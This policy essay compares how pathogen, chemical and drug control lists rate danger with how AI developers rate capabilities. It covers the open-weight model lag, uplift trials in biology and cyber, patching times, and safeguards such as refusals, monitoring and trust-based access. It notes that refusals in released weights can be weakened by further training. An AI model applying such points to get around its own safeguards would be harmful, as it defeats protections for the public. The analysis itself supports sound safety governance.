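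Other estimates concern particular abilities. AISI tested cyber skills. Barry also tested them in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, using a special version of Epoch AI's index. Tom's Hardware reports an estimate by Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, based on the length of tasks that models can complete.

| Source of the estimate | Date of estimate | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
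| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General | About 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Mozilla, in Tom's Hardware | September 2026 | Length of task | 4.4 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | General | About 3 months |

These estimates put the lag at months rather than years, but the number depends on the method. Epoch AI counts an open model as having caught up with an older leading model when their scores are too close to tell apart. When it required the open model's estimated score to be strictly higher, the average lag rose from four months to six.

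The lag also grows by a day every day until somebody publishes a better open model. Raschka found that Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading open-weight model, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November and 93 days behind by 3 December. A figure measured on release day is therefore lower than an average over the year. The leading American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was about six months behind.

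The true gap may be larger than public scores suggest. Epoch AI points out that open models tend to do worse on private tests, possibly because their developers work harder to improve scores on public ones. Leading companies also do not always release their best models. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found that public benchmarks underestimate the gap by almost a factor of two, so a four-month gap would be nearly eight months. It also cautions that private tests may overstate the gap, because testers often rent open models from outside providers, whose versions may perform worse than the originals.

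AISI's cyber tests show why a single figure for an open model's lag can hide differences between abilities. The institute gave models 70 short tasks, from beginner to expert level, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, an open model from June 2026, performed about as well as closed models released four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a model released nearly seven months earlier. AISI considers the second result weaker evidence because it comes from fewer simulations, and because AISI cannot tell whether a model stopped because it lacked cyber skill or because it could not carry out a long plan. The simulated networks also had no defenders.

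The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025, so it appears to have narrowed. But AISI warned that its result did not predict whether open models would match the large jumps in cyber ability that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made in April 2026. In the same month as that warning, AISI and the U.S. Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) jointly tested Kimi K3 and found it well below the newest closed models (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Barry's slightly longer lag in October may mean that the gap widened again, or only that the tests were different.

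OpenAI declared Astra Critical in cybersecurity on 1 September 2026. If open-weight models again lag by four to seven months, one with similar cyber skills would appear between January and April 2027. This projection is rough because the lag could change and the best open model might not be strong in the specific skills that made Astra Critical. Still, the estimates suggest that OpenAI's restrictions on Astra do more to give defenders time than to keep the capability rare permanently.

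Publishing a model's weights also does not let everyone run it immediately, because larger models need more hardware. According to Tom's Hardware, the best open model that fits on a single server scored about 10 points below the top of the index Mozilla used, and the best that fits on one processor scored 23 points below. But small models improve, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes a 2025 finding that models able to run on consumer hardware match the frontier within a year or less. So a company or government with a data centre may get a capability within months, and a person with a home computer somewhat later. People without the hardware can also rent access to an open model from a hosting company.

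### How many people use a model

The number of users matters most for harms that ordinary use can cause. If a popular model gives wrong medical advice once in every million conversations, it will do so about 100 times in 100 million conversations and about 10 times in 10 million. Unlike an anthrax release, this harm has a source that the company can correct for everyone at once.

For deliberate misuse, who the users are matters more than how many there are, because one capable attacker might be enough to cause a disaster. Suppose one person in 10 million would use a model to attempt a mass-casualty attack. A model with 500 million users would reach about 50 such people. If the company allowed only 10,000 randomly chosen users, the expected number of such people would fall to 0.001. But a determined attacker would try to be among the 10,000, so the real reduction would be smaller unless the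 company also checked who its users were.

### Systemic risk in the European code

European AI rules place extra duties on developers of the most advanced models to address systemic risk. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) lists three essential characteristics of such a risk. It comes specifically from the high-impact capabilities of advanced models. It significantly affects the European market, through its reach or through harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society. Its impact can also spread at scale across the value chain, from the developer through the companies that build products on the model to their customers.

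The Code adds six characteristics that can contribute to a risk being systemic. The table paraphrases them and adds a rough equivalent for disease.

| Characteristic | Meaning in the Code | Rough equivalent for disease |
|---|---|---|
| Depends on capability | The risk grows with the model's abilities or appears at the frontier | A more virulent strain causes worse illness |
| Depends on reach | The risk grows as the model reaches more people | More people drink from a contaminated supply |
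| High velocity | Harm can arrive faster than measures against it | Each generation of infection takes only a few days |
| Compounding or cascading | The risk can trigger other systemic risks or harms | An epidemic fills hospitals, so other patients go untreated |
| Hard or impossible to reverse | The changes persist, or need extraordinary effort to repair | Survivors have permanent injuries |
| Asymmetric impact | A few people or events can cause disproportionate harm | One release infects thousands of people |

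These characteristics all differ from contagion. Propagation across the value chain is mostly dissemination. If 1,000 products depend on one faulty model, the fault can reach all their customers without passing from one customer to another. In a cascade, as in contagion, each step leads to the next, but each step can be a different kind of harm. A cyberattack might cut off electricity, which closes a water plant, which makes people ill. A single R cannot describe that sequence, because R is the number of cases of the same thing that each case produces.

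Treating propagation as essential could exclude severe risks that spread little, just as requiring transmissibility would take ricin off the American list. A model that helped one group poison a city, for example, might cause enormous harm without much propagation through products or users. The Code avoids this problem by naming four risks that signatories must always assess: CBRN weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Companies use the general characteristics to look for other systemic risks.

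The Code doesn't score or weight these characteristics, so two companies could reach different conclusions about the same risk. But the characteristics include speed and reversibility, which R leaves out and which matter a lot when a capability spreads. The Code describes irreversibility in terms of harm that has already happened. Publishing a dangerous model's weights is also irreversible, even if nobody has misused the model yet, so a company that considered only the damage could overlook the point at which it can no longer respond.

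## Countermeasures: what can prevent, treat or reverse the harm

A countermeasure is anything that prevents, treats, contains or reverses a harm, such as a vaccine, a drug or a software patch. A new vaccine can sharply reduce the number of people a virus could kill, even if the virus itself is no less deadly. Officials who take countermeasures into account therefore have to revise their ratings as medicine improves or supplies run down.

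### Why a treatment counts against listing

The American statute on select agents asks whether drugs and vaccines are available and how well they work. Suppose an outbreak would kill 1,000 people without treatment, and a drug prevents 90 percent of deaths among the patients who receive it. If the drug reaches 80 percent of patients, the number of deaths is

1,000 × (1 − 0.9 × 0.8) = 280

If the drug reaches only 20 percent of the people who need it, 820 people die, even though the drug is just as effective. A treatment that is both effective and widely available counts against listing, because listing then prevents less harm but burdens laboratories just as much.

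A pathogen can stay on the list even if a treatment exists. Antibiotics work against plague if patients receive them early enough, yet plague is in Tier 1. In the 2022 study that scored 73 pathogens, the availability of countermeasures accounted for 3 of the 29 units of weight. Going from no countermeasure to an excellent one would lower a pathogen's total by about 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1. The full effect could be larger, because the study also scored deaths and the length of hospital stays, both of which a good drug reduces.

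A rating can fall as countermeasures improve, but it can also rise. Rotz and colleagues expected the rating for smallpox to fall once the United States had enough vaccine. They also warned that eliminating a disease could add new agents to the list, because people gradually lose their immunity. The same concern contributed to CDC's decision to list the SARS virus in 2012.

### Whether listing slows research

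Researchers usually need the pathogen itself to develop a vaccine against it. According to Morse (2015), in *Pathogen Security*, the microbiologists Arturo Casadevall and David Relman argued that the select agent rules might hinder work on countermeasures and leave society more vulnerable to attacks and natural epidemics. If they are right, the rules could partly defeat their own purpose, because listing a virus partly for its lack of a vaccine would delay the development of one.

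The 2022 study's logic tree begins with this problem, which is why it ruled out the COVID-19 virus. That case was easy because the virus was already infecting people everywhere, so locking up laboratory samples would have protected hardly anyone. The choice is harder for a virus such as SARS, which no longer circulates. Laboratory samples are a likely source of a new outbreak, but researchers also need them to prepare for one.

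The best evidence on whether listing slowed research is a study by Beatrice Dias and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University, which Morse summarises. They counted papers per million dollars of funding before and after 2002, when Congress extended the rules to possession and use. For comparison, they included *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, which commonly causes hospital infections but is not a select agent. The last column of the table, calculated from their figures, shows how many times more each paper cost after 2002.

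| Organism | Select agent | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 | Increase in cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax bacterium | Yes | 17 | 3 | 5.7 times |
| Ebola virus | Yes | 14 | 6 | 2.3 times |
| *Klebsiella pneumoniae* | No | 26 | 17 | 1.5 times |

The university's own account, CMU Portugal's *Carnegie Mellon researchers show that the USA PATRIOT Act*, reports a two- to fivefold increase in the cost of select agent research. But research on the unlisted organism also became more expensive. Divided by that organism's increase, the cost rose by a factor of about 3.7 for anthrax and 1.5 for Ebola.

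The rules may not explain all of that remaining difference. Morse points out that the study did not account for the kind of research the money paid for, or for the rising cost of animal experiments in high-security laboratories. *Klebsiella* research rarely needs such laboratories, so the comparison cannot correct for that cost. Funding also grew after the attacks of 2001, and a sudden increase may take years to produce papers.

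Scientists also published many more papers in total each year on anthrax and Ebola after the rules took effect. New researchers entered the field, although many did not stay. International collaboration declined for anthrax but not for Ebola. In surveys from 2004 and 2005, about 40 percent of select agent researchers said they had spent research money on required security upgrades. In a later survey, 93 percent still agreed that the government should regulate these agents.

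Morse worked at CDC and had co-chaired the committee that designed the framework for the original rules, so he was not neutral. But his objections to the cost figures are sound. Anderson-Samways and Acharya call the evidence that the rules hindered biodefence "limited and mixed", but they cite Morse for this, so their judgement does not independently support his.

The rules probably made each piece of research more expensive, while extra government money kept the total amount of research growing. Research on a pathogen that attracts no extra money might fare worse, which would fit complaints from *Brucella* researchers that the restrictions had slowed work on wildlife vaccines. None of these figures measures how many vaccines or drugs the rules delayed, which matters most for this criterion.

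### Model safeguards and societal defences

Countermeasures for AI include model safeguards and societal defences, which work outside the model, such as vaccines, software patches and checks on orders for synthetic DNA.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework describes three ways to stop malicious users. The company can train the model to refuse harmful requests even when users try to trick it, monitor use and intervene before the harm grows too large, or give access only to people it trusts. For a model that might cause harm on its own, the options include human and automated oversight of its actions and limits on the systems it can reach.

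When a developer or government rates how dangerous a capability is, it should take into account society's defences, such as vaccines, but not the model's own safeguards, such as filters. The select agent list already works this way. A vaccine is a reason to take a virus off the list, but secure storage is not, because the listing itself requires it. If safeguards lowered a model's capability rating, a company could add a filter, declare the model below the threshold and then have no obligation to keep the filter.

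A safeguard on one model protects people only from that model. Suppose five models have the same capability and attackers make 20 attempts with each. One developer adds a safeguard that stops 95 percent of attempts on its model. If the attackers don't switch models, 81 of the 100 attempts still get through. If they switch, nearly all 100 may. A patch that protects 60 percent of targets would stop about 60 attempts, whichever models the attackers used.

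Once a model's weights are released, the developer can no longer monitor its use, and anyone can weaken its refusals by further training. OpenAI's framework acknowledges that releasing weights can make an earlier report on safeguards inapplicable. It adds that OpenAI's own safeguards can do less to reduce the overall risk if another company releases a similarly capable model without comparable protections.

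A company can leave safeguards out of its assessment of a model's capability and count them later, when it decides whether to release the model. OpenAI does this by assessing capability first and then judging whether the safeguards are sufficient. Counting safeguards later addresses an objection some careful developers might raise, that ignoring them treats a well-protected model like an unprotected one. Safeguards are also often the fastest protection available, since a company can block a user within minutes.

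Societal defences also have limits. A patch fixes one flaw, but a model that found that flaw can look for others. A vaccine against a known virus may not work against a new one. One successful patch is therefore a poor reason to lower the rating of a general ability to find flaws. A lasting improvement in how quickly defenders fix all kinds of flaws would be a much better one.

### Irremediable harm

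In OpenAI's criteria, countermeasures matter mainly to the test of whether harm is "instantaneous or irremediable", which covers what people can do after the harm occurs. This test does not directly cover prevention, but a very strong defence could make the harm implausible, in which case the harm would fail OpenAI's separate plausibility test.

Whether a harm counts as remediable also depends on which outcome is assessed. Suppose a slow-acting disease infects 100,000 people and an effective drug is in stock. Doctors can remedy most of the harm if the outcome is infection. But death cannot be remedied, so if the outcome is death, almost any harm that is severe because of its death toll is irremediable. OpenAI's wording does not specify which outcome to use. CDC avoids the problem by asking about treatment for the illness.

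A remedy may also fail when people need it. Backups normally make data loss reversible. But *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), a summary of break-ins investigated by Google's security firm Mandiant, reports that criminals who hold data for ransom increasingly attacked the backups too. Some victims then had to pay or rebuild their systems. An evaluator should therefore ask whether a remedy exists, whether it would survive the attack, and whether it would arrive in time.

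### Patching times

Attackers often start using a software flaw before a patch exists, and organisations need time to install the patch once it is released. The table shows how long these steps take, using data from Mandiant, a Verizon study, and a report by IBM and Red Hat. *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year* (CyberScoop) describes the Verizon study, which covered more than 13,000 organisations. *AI makes finding open source flaws easier* (Kumari, 2026) describes the IBM and Red Hat report, from October 2026.

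| Step | Time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers exploit a flaw | 7 days before the patch, on average, in 2025 | Kutscher |
| Organisations fully patch a flaw | Median of 43 days, up from 32 a year earlier | CyberScoop |
| Organisations fix serious flaws in applications | Average of 55 days | Kumari |
| Organisations fix half of the flaws in components made by others | 358 days | Kumari |

If attackers start exploiting a flaw seven days before its patch is released and an organisation installs the patch 43 days after release, the organisation is exposed for 50 days. Installing patches twice as fast would remove about three weeks of that exposure, but none of the week before release. The figures are only illustrative because they come from different studies, which may not start counting at the same event. Mandiant's average also covers only flaws that attackers used, and a few exploited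 very early could make it negative.

Defenders were already behind when the most capable AI models of 2026 appeared. Kutscher does not consider 2025 a year when AI directly caused breaches. Yet in the Verizon study, organisations fully fixed only 26 percent of the flaws that a U.S. government catalogue lists as known to have been exploited, down from 38 percent a year earlier.

AI can now shorten the time attackers need to exploit a software flaw, leaving developers less time to patch it. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports computer scientist Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can turn public clues about a flaw into a working attack. Developers traditionally keep a flaw secret until a patch is ready, but secrecy helps less if a few clues are enough to reveal the flaw.

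Defenders' work is harder to speed up. Kumari explains that a fix in a shared component doesn't automatically reach every product that uses it. Each organisation has to find its affected systems, test the fix and install it. For one hypothetical flaw, IBM and Red Hat estimated that 285,000 applications would need 5.7 million hours of engineering work, or 20 hours each.

Rushed patching can also cause harm. The share of open-source fixes that needed another fix within 90 days rose from under 0.5 percent to 2.3 percent in 2026, according to research by the firm Terra Security described in ITPro's *Hackers are using patches to create vulnerability ‘maps’* (2026). Terra did not attribute the rise directly to AI, and closer scrutiny of patches may explain part of it. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports November outages at organisations including Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the Federal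 Aviation Administration, which suggest that rushed patching is breaking systems.

### Vaccine times

A vaccine takes much longer to develop than most software patches. Western regulators first authorised COVID-19 vaccines in December 2020, about 11 months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. In 2021 CEPI, an international coalition that funds vaccine development, set a goal of cutting that time to 100 days in future pandemics.

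An outbreak can grow enormously in that time. The next table uses the reproduction number, R, to show how an outbreak grows from one case, with five days between generations of infection. The totals include everyone infected so far.

| Time since the first case | Total cases if R is 2 | Total cases if R is 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 days | About 2.1 million | 64 |
| 330 days | More than the world's population | About 5,900 |

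The result for R = 2 at 330 days is impossible, because R would have fallen long before then. But the calculation shows that even a 100-day vaccine could come too late for millions of people unless other measures slowed the spread. The calculation also leaves out the time doctors need to notice the outbreak and factories need to make enough doses.

Isolation and distancing can give vaccine developers time because an epidemic usually starts small. They help much less against a single large release of a non-contagious agent. Software attacks can resemble either case, since some spread from computer to computer and others hit many organisations at once. For both diseases and software, a countermeasure already in place protects people far better than one that still needs developing.

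### Using the interval to build defences

Open-weight models lag the best closed ones by about four to seven months in cyber skills, and some people want society to use this time to strengthen its defences before a dangerous capability becomes widely available. *Fears of an AI cyber apocalypse are a bit premature*, an editorial in the newspaper Times Leader, argues that defenders have at least a temporary advantage and a "crucial window" to fix their systems. It recommends automatic security updates, more money for essential open-source software, and early access to advanced models for vetted defenders.

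Some evidence supports this optimism. The editorial cites a Google report that attackers had exploited only about 0.2 percent of the flaws found in the first half of 2026, although that figure excludes undetected attacks. It also says a Microsoft tool took about 22 minutes and $3.60 on average to check each suspected flaw in Linux, a widely used operating system. Defenders can therefore afford to examine old software that nobody would have paid an expert to inspect.

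The strongest evidence against it comes from Project Glasswing, which Anthropic started in April 2026 so that defenders could use its model Claude Mythos Preview to find software flaws. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 37,966 findings in Anthropic's records, with only 217 of them (about 0.6 percent) marked as fixed. Since September, Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings and only 15 fixes.

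The true share of flaws fixed is probably higher. Anthropic had made only 7,349 of the findings public, and its records may not include every repair. The records also appear to leave out most of the work of Glasswing's partners, who found more than 129,000 flaws between April and July, according to the editorial. But the 217 fixes are still only about 3 percent of Anthropic's public findings.

The main delay seems to come from the work people have to do after a model reports a flaw. According to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026), Anthropic describes human checking as the bottleneck. VulnCheck found that the developers of curl, a common tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports. The sample is small, but each false report takes time that volunteers could have spent on a real flaw. Paying people to check reports and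 install fixes may therefore help more than giving defenders a better model for finding flaws.

The interval is also short compared with normal repair times. If organisations take 358 days to fix half of the flaws in third-party components, and fix a constant share of the remaining flaws each day, they would fix about 21 percent in four months and 33 percent in seven. Emergency work can go faster, so a short interval is still useful for protecting the most important systems, though it is not long enough to repair everything.

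In biology, it makes more sense to spend the interval on general preparations, such as disease surveillance and laboratory testing, that would help against many threats than on a vaccine against a threat nobody has identified. The CDC took this approach in 1999 with its Category C agents, which might become dangerous later. It improved detection of unexplained illnesses instead of preparing for each agent separately.

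An interval should lower a capability's rating only if people use it to put defences in place. For cyber capabilities, the rating could depend on how many fixes organisations had installed, much as the rating for smallpox depended on vaccine stocks. The Verizon figure of 26 percent predates Glasswing, so Verizon's next annual study could give an early indication of whether the extra time has helped.

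## What a capability adds to harm and to lawful work

Smallpox virus is just as deadly if another laboratory also keeps it, but a model that explains how to break into a computer adds little danger if a free manual explains it equally well. Severity, spread and countermeasures do not capture this difference, so most developers also consider uplift, or how much more a person can achieve with the model than with other available tools. The three criteria also ignore lawful work, so a rule based on them alone would treat a model that mostly helps hospitals repair their computers the same as one that mostly helps criminals.

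### Absolute and relative uplift

Let *p*₀ be the chance that somebody succeeds at a harmful task without the model, and *p*₁ the chance with it. Then

absolute uplift = *p*₁ − *p*₀

relative uplift = *p*₁ ÷ *p*₀

The two measures can rank models in opposite orders, as two invented models show.

| | Success without the model | Success with the model | Absolute uplift | Relative uplift | Extra successes in 1,000 attempts |
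|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.09 percentage points | 10 times | 0.9 |
| Model B | 30% | 45% | 15 percentage points | 1.5 times | 150 |

Absolute uplift is the better guide to expected harm, because multiplying it by the number of attempts gives the number of extra successes. Model A could still be more dangerous if its task is a mass-casualty attack and Model B's is a small fraud. Relative uplift is useful when nobody knows the real success rate, since analysts can measure a ratio in a trial and apply it to their own estimate of *p*₀. They must assume that the ratio is the same outside the trial, but it cannot always be, since a tenfold increase is impossible if 30 percent of people already succeed.

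Both measures miss harm from extra attempts. Suppose 10 people a year would try something with a 1 percent chance of success. If a model makes the task look easy and 30 people try, the expected number of successes rises from 0.1 to 0.3 a year, even if the model doesn't improve anyone's chance of success. A trial that assigns the same task to everyone cannot detect this increase.

### The largest laboratory trial

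*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety filters off, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked without instruction on five tasks that together model the production of a virus from a known genetic sequence.

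The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2 percent), as did five of the 76 without (6.6 percent). The absolute uplift was −1.4 percentage points and the relative uplift was 0.79. With so few successes, chance could easily explain the difference. The 95 percent interval for the ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with anything from a large reduction in success to more than a doubling.

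Other results were more favourable to the models. Success rates were higher with a model on four of the five tasks, and the largest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8 percent succeeded with a model and 55.3 percent without. In an unplanned analysis, the researchers pooled all five tasks and estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with an interval of 0.74 to 2.62. People with models also got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

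The trial is fairly good evidence that mid-2025 models did not make novices five or ten times as likely to succeed in a laboratory, but it is weak evidence against a smaller effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without models and 40 percent with them. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

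It also covers only part of what an attacker would have to do. The participants had a fully equipped laboratory, did not need to obtain materials, and never combined the separate tasks into one project. However, they may have underused the models. Forty percent never uploaded an image for a model to examine, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. A determined person with more practice might gain more from the models.

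The result surprised people who had looked mainly at test scores. A co-author of the trial, writing for METR (2026), recalls that OpenAI's o3 model had beaten 94 percent of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Experts and skilled forecasters had overestimated both groups, predicting that 27 percent of participants with models and 12 percent of the others would complete the core tasks.

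A large uplift in laboratory skill would raise the danger by a smaller factor, because an attacker faces other obstacles too. In Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters judged that a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift. This estimate is only the forecasters' opinion.

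### Studies of written and computer work

Uplift looks much larger when the whole task takes place on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang (2026) found that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (interval 2.63 to 6.87). The newsletter commentary *Novice Uplift?* gives the underlying rates as about 5 percent without models and 17 percent with them, an absolute uplift of 12 percentage points. The ratio of those rates is 3.4, so the published figure presumably comes from a statistical model rather than simple division. Even with models, novices got most answers wrong. The models often did better alone than with a novice, which suggests that the novices did not use them as effectively as they could have.

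AISI found a similar ratio. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*, non-experts using models were almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for recreating a virus as those using only the internet. AISI also reported that novices with models can succeed at hard laboratory tasks. That does not by itself show that the models helped, because a few people in the trial by Hong and colleagues succeeded without one.

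*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Amazon, compared written attack plans. Most participants needed to have a little college-level training in the relevant science. Some planned with a model from the start, some without one, and some wrote a plan alone and then revised it with a model. This design separates help with creating a plan from help with improving one. Specialists then graded the plans without knowing which group had written each one.

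Some of the plans written with a model contained instructions as good as an expert's, but the study confirmed a material uplift only for radiological weapons. An impressive answer does not by itself show uplift, because people may be able to find equally good instructions elsewhere. Amazon has a commercial interest in the result. The study also evaluated only the plans and did not test whether anyone could carry them out.

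Measured uplift also depends on who uses the model. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of this research, suggests that people with some university training in biology may gain more than novices because they ask more precise questions and can judge the answers. Hong and colleagues found no sign that experience changed the model's effect on how well participants grew cells, but all the participants had relatively little experience. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* describes a trial for AISI designed to separate the effects of skill and AI tools. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people of differing skill attempted a set of hacking challenges, half of them with AI tools.

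No randomised laboratory trial with models from 2026 appears to have been published. Anthropic ran two uplift trials for its April 2026 model, Claude Mythos Preview, according to the contents list of the model's system card. One covered virology protocols and the other a catastrophic biological scenario. Laboratory trials are slower. The one by Hong and colleagues cost $1.9 million and occupied a team of four for more than a year, and METR notes that four new frontier models came out while it was running.

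The METR article proposes running such trials about twice a year and relying on quicker tests in between. If a trial shows more uplift than expected, the developer can tighten the safeguards on a model it has already released. This is a sensible plan for closed models but doesn't work for open-weight ones.

### Which tools count as the baseline

Every measure of uplift needs a value for *p*₀, and developers disagree about which tools this baseline should include. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and helped fund the laboratory trial, compared its members' choices in *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). OpenAI used the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic used the online resources of 2023. Microsoft used whatever was currently available, including open-weight models, and Meta included other frontier models.

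The choice of baseline can decide whether a model crosses a threshold. Suppose 1 percent of novices could complete a dangerous task with 2021 tools, and five companies release models one after another, each raising the success rate by one percentage point. With the fifth model, the rate is five points higher than with 2021 tools but only one point higher than with the fourth model.

| Model | Success rate | Added to the best earlier tool | Added to the tools of 2021 |
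|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2% | 1 point | 1 point |
| Second | 3% | 1 point | 2 points |
| Third | 4% | 1 point | 3 points |
| Fourth | 5% | 1 point | 4 points |
| Fifth | 6% | 1 point | 5 points |

If every company restricts models that add more than 1.5 points to the success rate, and the baseline includes earlier models, none of the five is restricted even though the success rate has risen sixfold. The Frontier Model Forum calls this gradual increase "risk creep". With the 2021 baseline, every model after the first is restricted.

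But a fixed baseline can overstate the effect of withholding one model. The fifth company could point out that withholding its model would lower the success rate from 6 percent to 5, not to 1, because the other four models would still be available. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) accepts that a baseline year keeps the standard from shifting but warns that it may become too inflexible as other sources of risk change. A fixed baseline is also increasingly hard to test. Hong and colleagues had to block even the AI summaries in search engines to keep their comparison group from using AI, and four of the 76 people still reported using AI tools occasionally.

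A developer needs both a fixed and a moving baseline. The fixed one is better for deciding whether a capability is dangerous enough to need safeguards, because it measures the total increase. The moving one shows how much a particular company can achieve by acting alone. OpenAI kept the 2021 baseline for biological and chemical weapons in its May 2026 governance framework.

Neither baseline sets a limit on how much uplift is acceptable. The Frontier Model Forum reports that its members all describe the limit in words such as "significant", "meaningful" or "material", which leaves each company to decide what counts. Two companies could agree on the baseline year and the test result and still disagree about whether the model had exceeded the limit.

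### When a rival releases a dangerous model

OpenAI lets the moving baseline back in when it chooses safeguards, because its own can achieve less once a rival has released a dangerous model without comparable ones. Under the Preparedness Framework, if OpenAI can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a High or Critical model with weaker protections, it may adjust the safeguards it requires, but only if it

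- judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- publicly acknowledges the change;
- keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and shares information to support that claim.

The argument for this clause is reasonable. If attackers can get the same help from a rival's model, a strict filter at OpenAI inconveniences honest users and may stop very few attacks. Safeguards might even do harm if they drive customers to the less careful company. The 2022 pathogen study ruled out listing the COVID-19 virus for similar reasons.

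A rival's model rarely makes a capability equally available to everyone, since it may be less capable, need expensive hardware or have far fewer users. The third condition, that OpenAI's safeguards remain more protective than the rival's, also allows large cuts. If the rival's filter stops 10 percent of harmful requests, OpenAI could lower its own rate from 95 percent to 20 and still meet that condition. Only the first condition would prevent this, and OpenAI itself judges whether it is met.

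The Frontier Model Forum objects more broadly to moving baselines because one irresponsible developer could shift the baseline for everybody. If each company only has to be slightly better than the worst one, they may all end up nearly as bad. OpenAI's requirement to announce any change reduces this danger a little, because governments and competitors would have a chance to object. An outside body that checked the first condition would reduce it more.

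Other companies had similar provisions in 2025. Anthropic could reconsider its safeguards if a competitor passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection, but it promised to remain more conservative than that competitor and to press for regulation. Google said its security measures might depend on whether others adopted them. It also said it might relax them for a model if models at least as capable were widely available and had not demonstrably contributed to severe risks. That last condition is worrying because it could take a disaster to show that the available models were dangerous.

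OpenAI's Preparedness Framework still contains the clause, though the company's 2026 governance framework does not repeat it. Even without using the clause, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group considers the risk from other companies' models when deciding whether safeguards are sufficient. This could soon matter in cybersecurity, since an open-weight model may match Astra's skills early in 2027.

### How chemical and drug laws weigh lawful use

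Unlike the American criteria for select agents, those for some other control lists include lawful use.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, sorts toxic chemicals and their ingredients into three schedules. Schedule 1 covers chemicals that pose a high risk and have little or no peaceful use, such as the nerve agent sarin. A country may hold no more than one tonne of them in total, and only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes. Schedule 2 chemicals pose a significant risk and have some peaceful uses, but industry does not make them in large commercial quantities.

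Schedule 3 of the Chemical Weapons Convention covers chemicals that may have large-scale commercial uses. Phosgene caused most of the gas deaths of the First World War, but it is on Schedule 3 because factories need it to make plastics. Governments must declare plants that produce more than 30 tonnes of it a year, and inspectors may visit the larger ones. Chlorine, which armies have also used as a weapon, is on no schedule. That use is still illegal because the treaty bans any toxic chemical intended for use as a weapon.

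American drug law gives lawful use even more weight. Under the Controlled Substances Act of 1970, a drug belongs in Schedule I if it has a high potential for abuse, no accepted medical use in the United States and no accepted safe way to use it under medical supervision. A drug with a similar potential for abuse but an accepted medical use belongs in Schedule II. Heroin is in Schedule I, while fentanyl, which can be about 50 times as strong, is in Schedule II because doctors use it for anaesthesia and severe pain.

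The sedative GHB is in Schedule I, but approved medicines that contain it, which doctors prescribe for the sleep disorder narcolepsy, are in Schedule III. The molecule is the same, but the approved product reaches patients through a controlled route.

In both systems, a lawful use changes how officials control a substance without making the substance any less dangerous. This is a good model for AI. A developer that lowered a capability's danger rating because the capability was useful would lose track of the hazard. It could instead keep the rating and still let more people use the capability under suitable conditions. The drug schedules also have a problem that AI restrictions could repeat. Researchers have long complained that Schedule I restrictions make it harder to do the studies that could establish a medical use, which may be part of why a drug stays in Schedule I.

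### Verified access for defenders

Finding software flaws is an especially difficult case because attackers and defenders begin with the same work. A hospital's security team and a criminal gang might both ask a model to search the same program for weaknesses. In its announcement of Claude Fable 5, Anthropic acknowledges that in much advanced use of its models, the same queries serve both kinds of user.

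Developers often cannot distinguish harmful from lawful uses by filtering requests alone, so they also consider who is asking. OpenAI calls this trust-based access and counts it as a safeguard if the people given access will not use the model to cause the severe harm in question. The developer blocks the risky abilities for the general public, checks the identity and purpose of people who need them, and removes the block for those it approves. It can then monitor approved users and withdraw their access.

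Anthropic releases one model under two names. Fable 5, released in June 2026, is for general use and has safeguards that block high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5 is the same model with the relevant safeguards lifted, and Anthropic offers it only to a few trusted partners, beginning with those in Project Glasswing. The Decoder reports that Anthropic is widening access gradually in coordination with the U.S. government. Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) describes the same arrangement for the successors, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. OpenAI's counterpart for Astra is Daybreak Blue.

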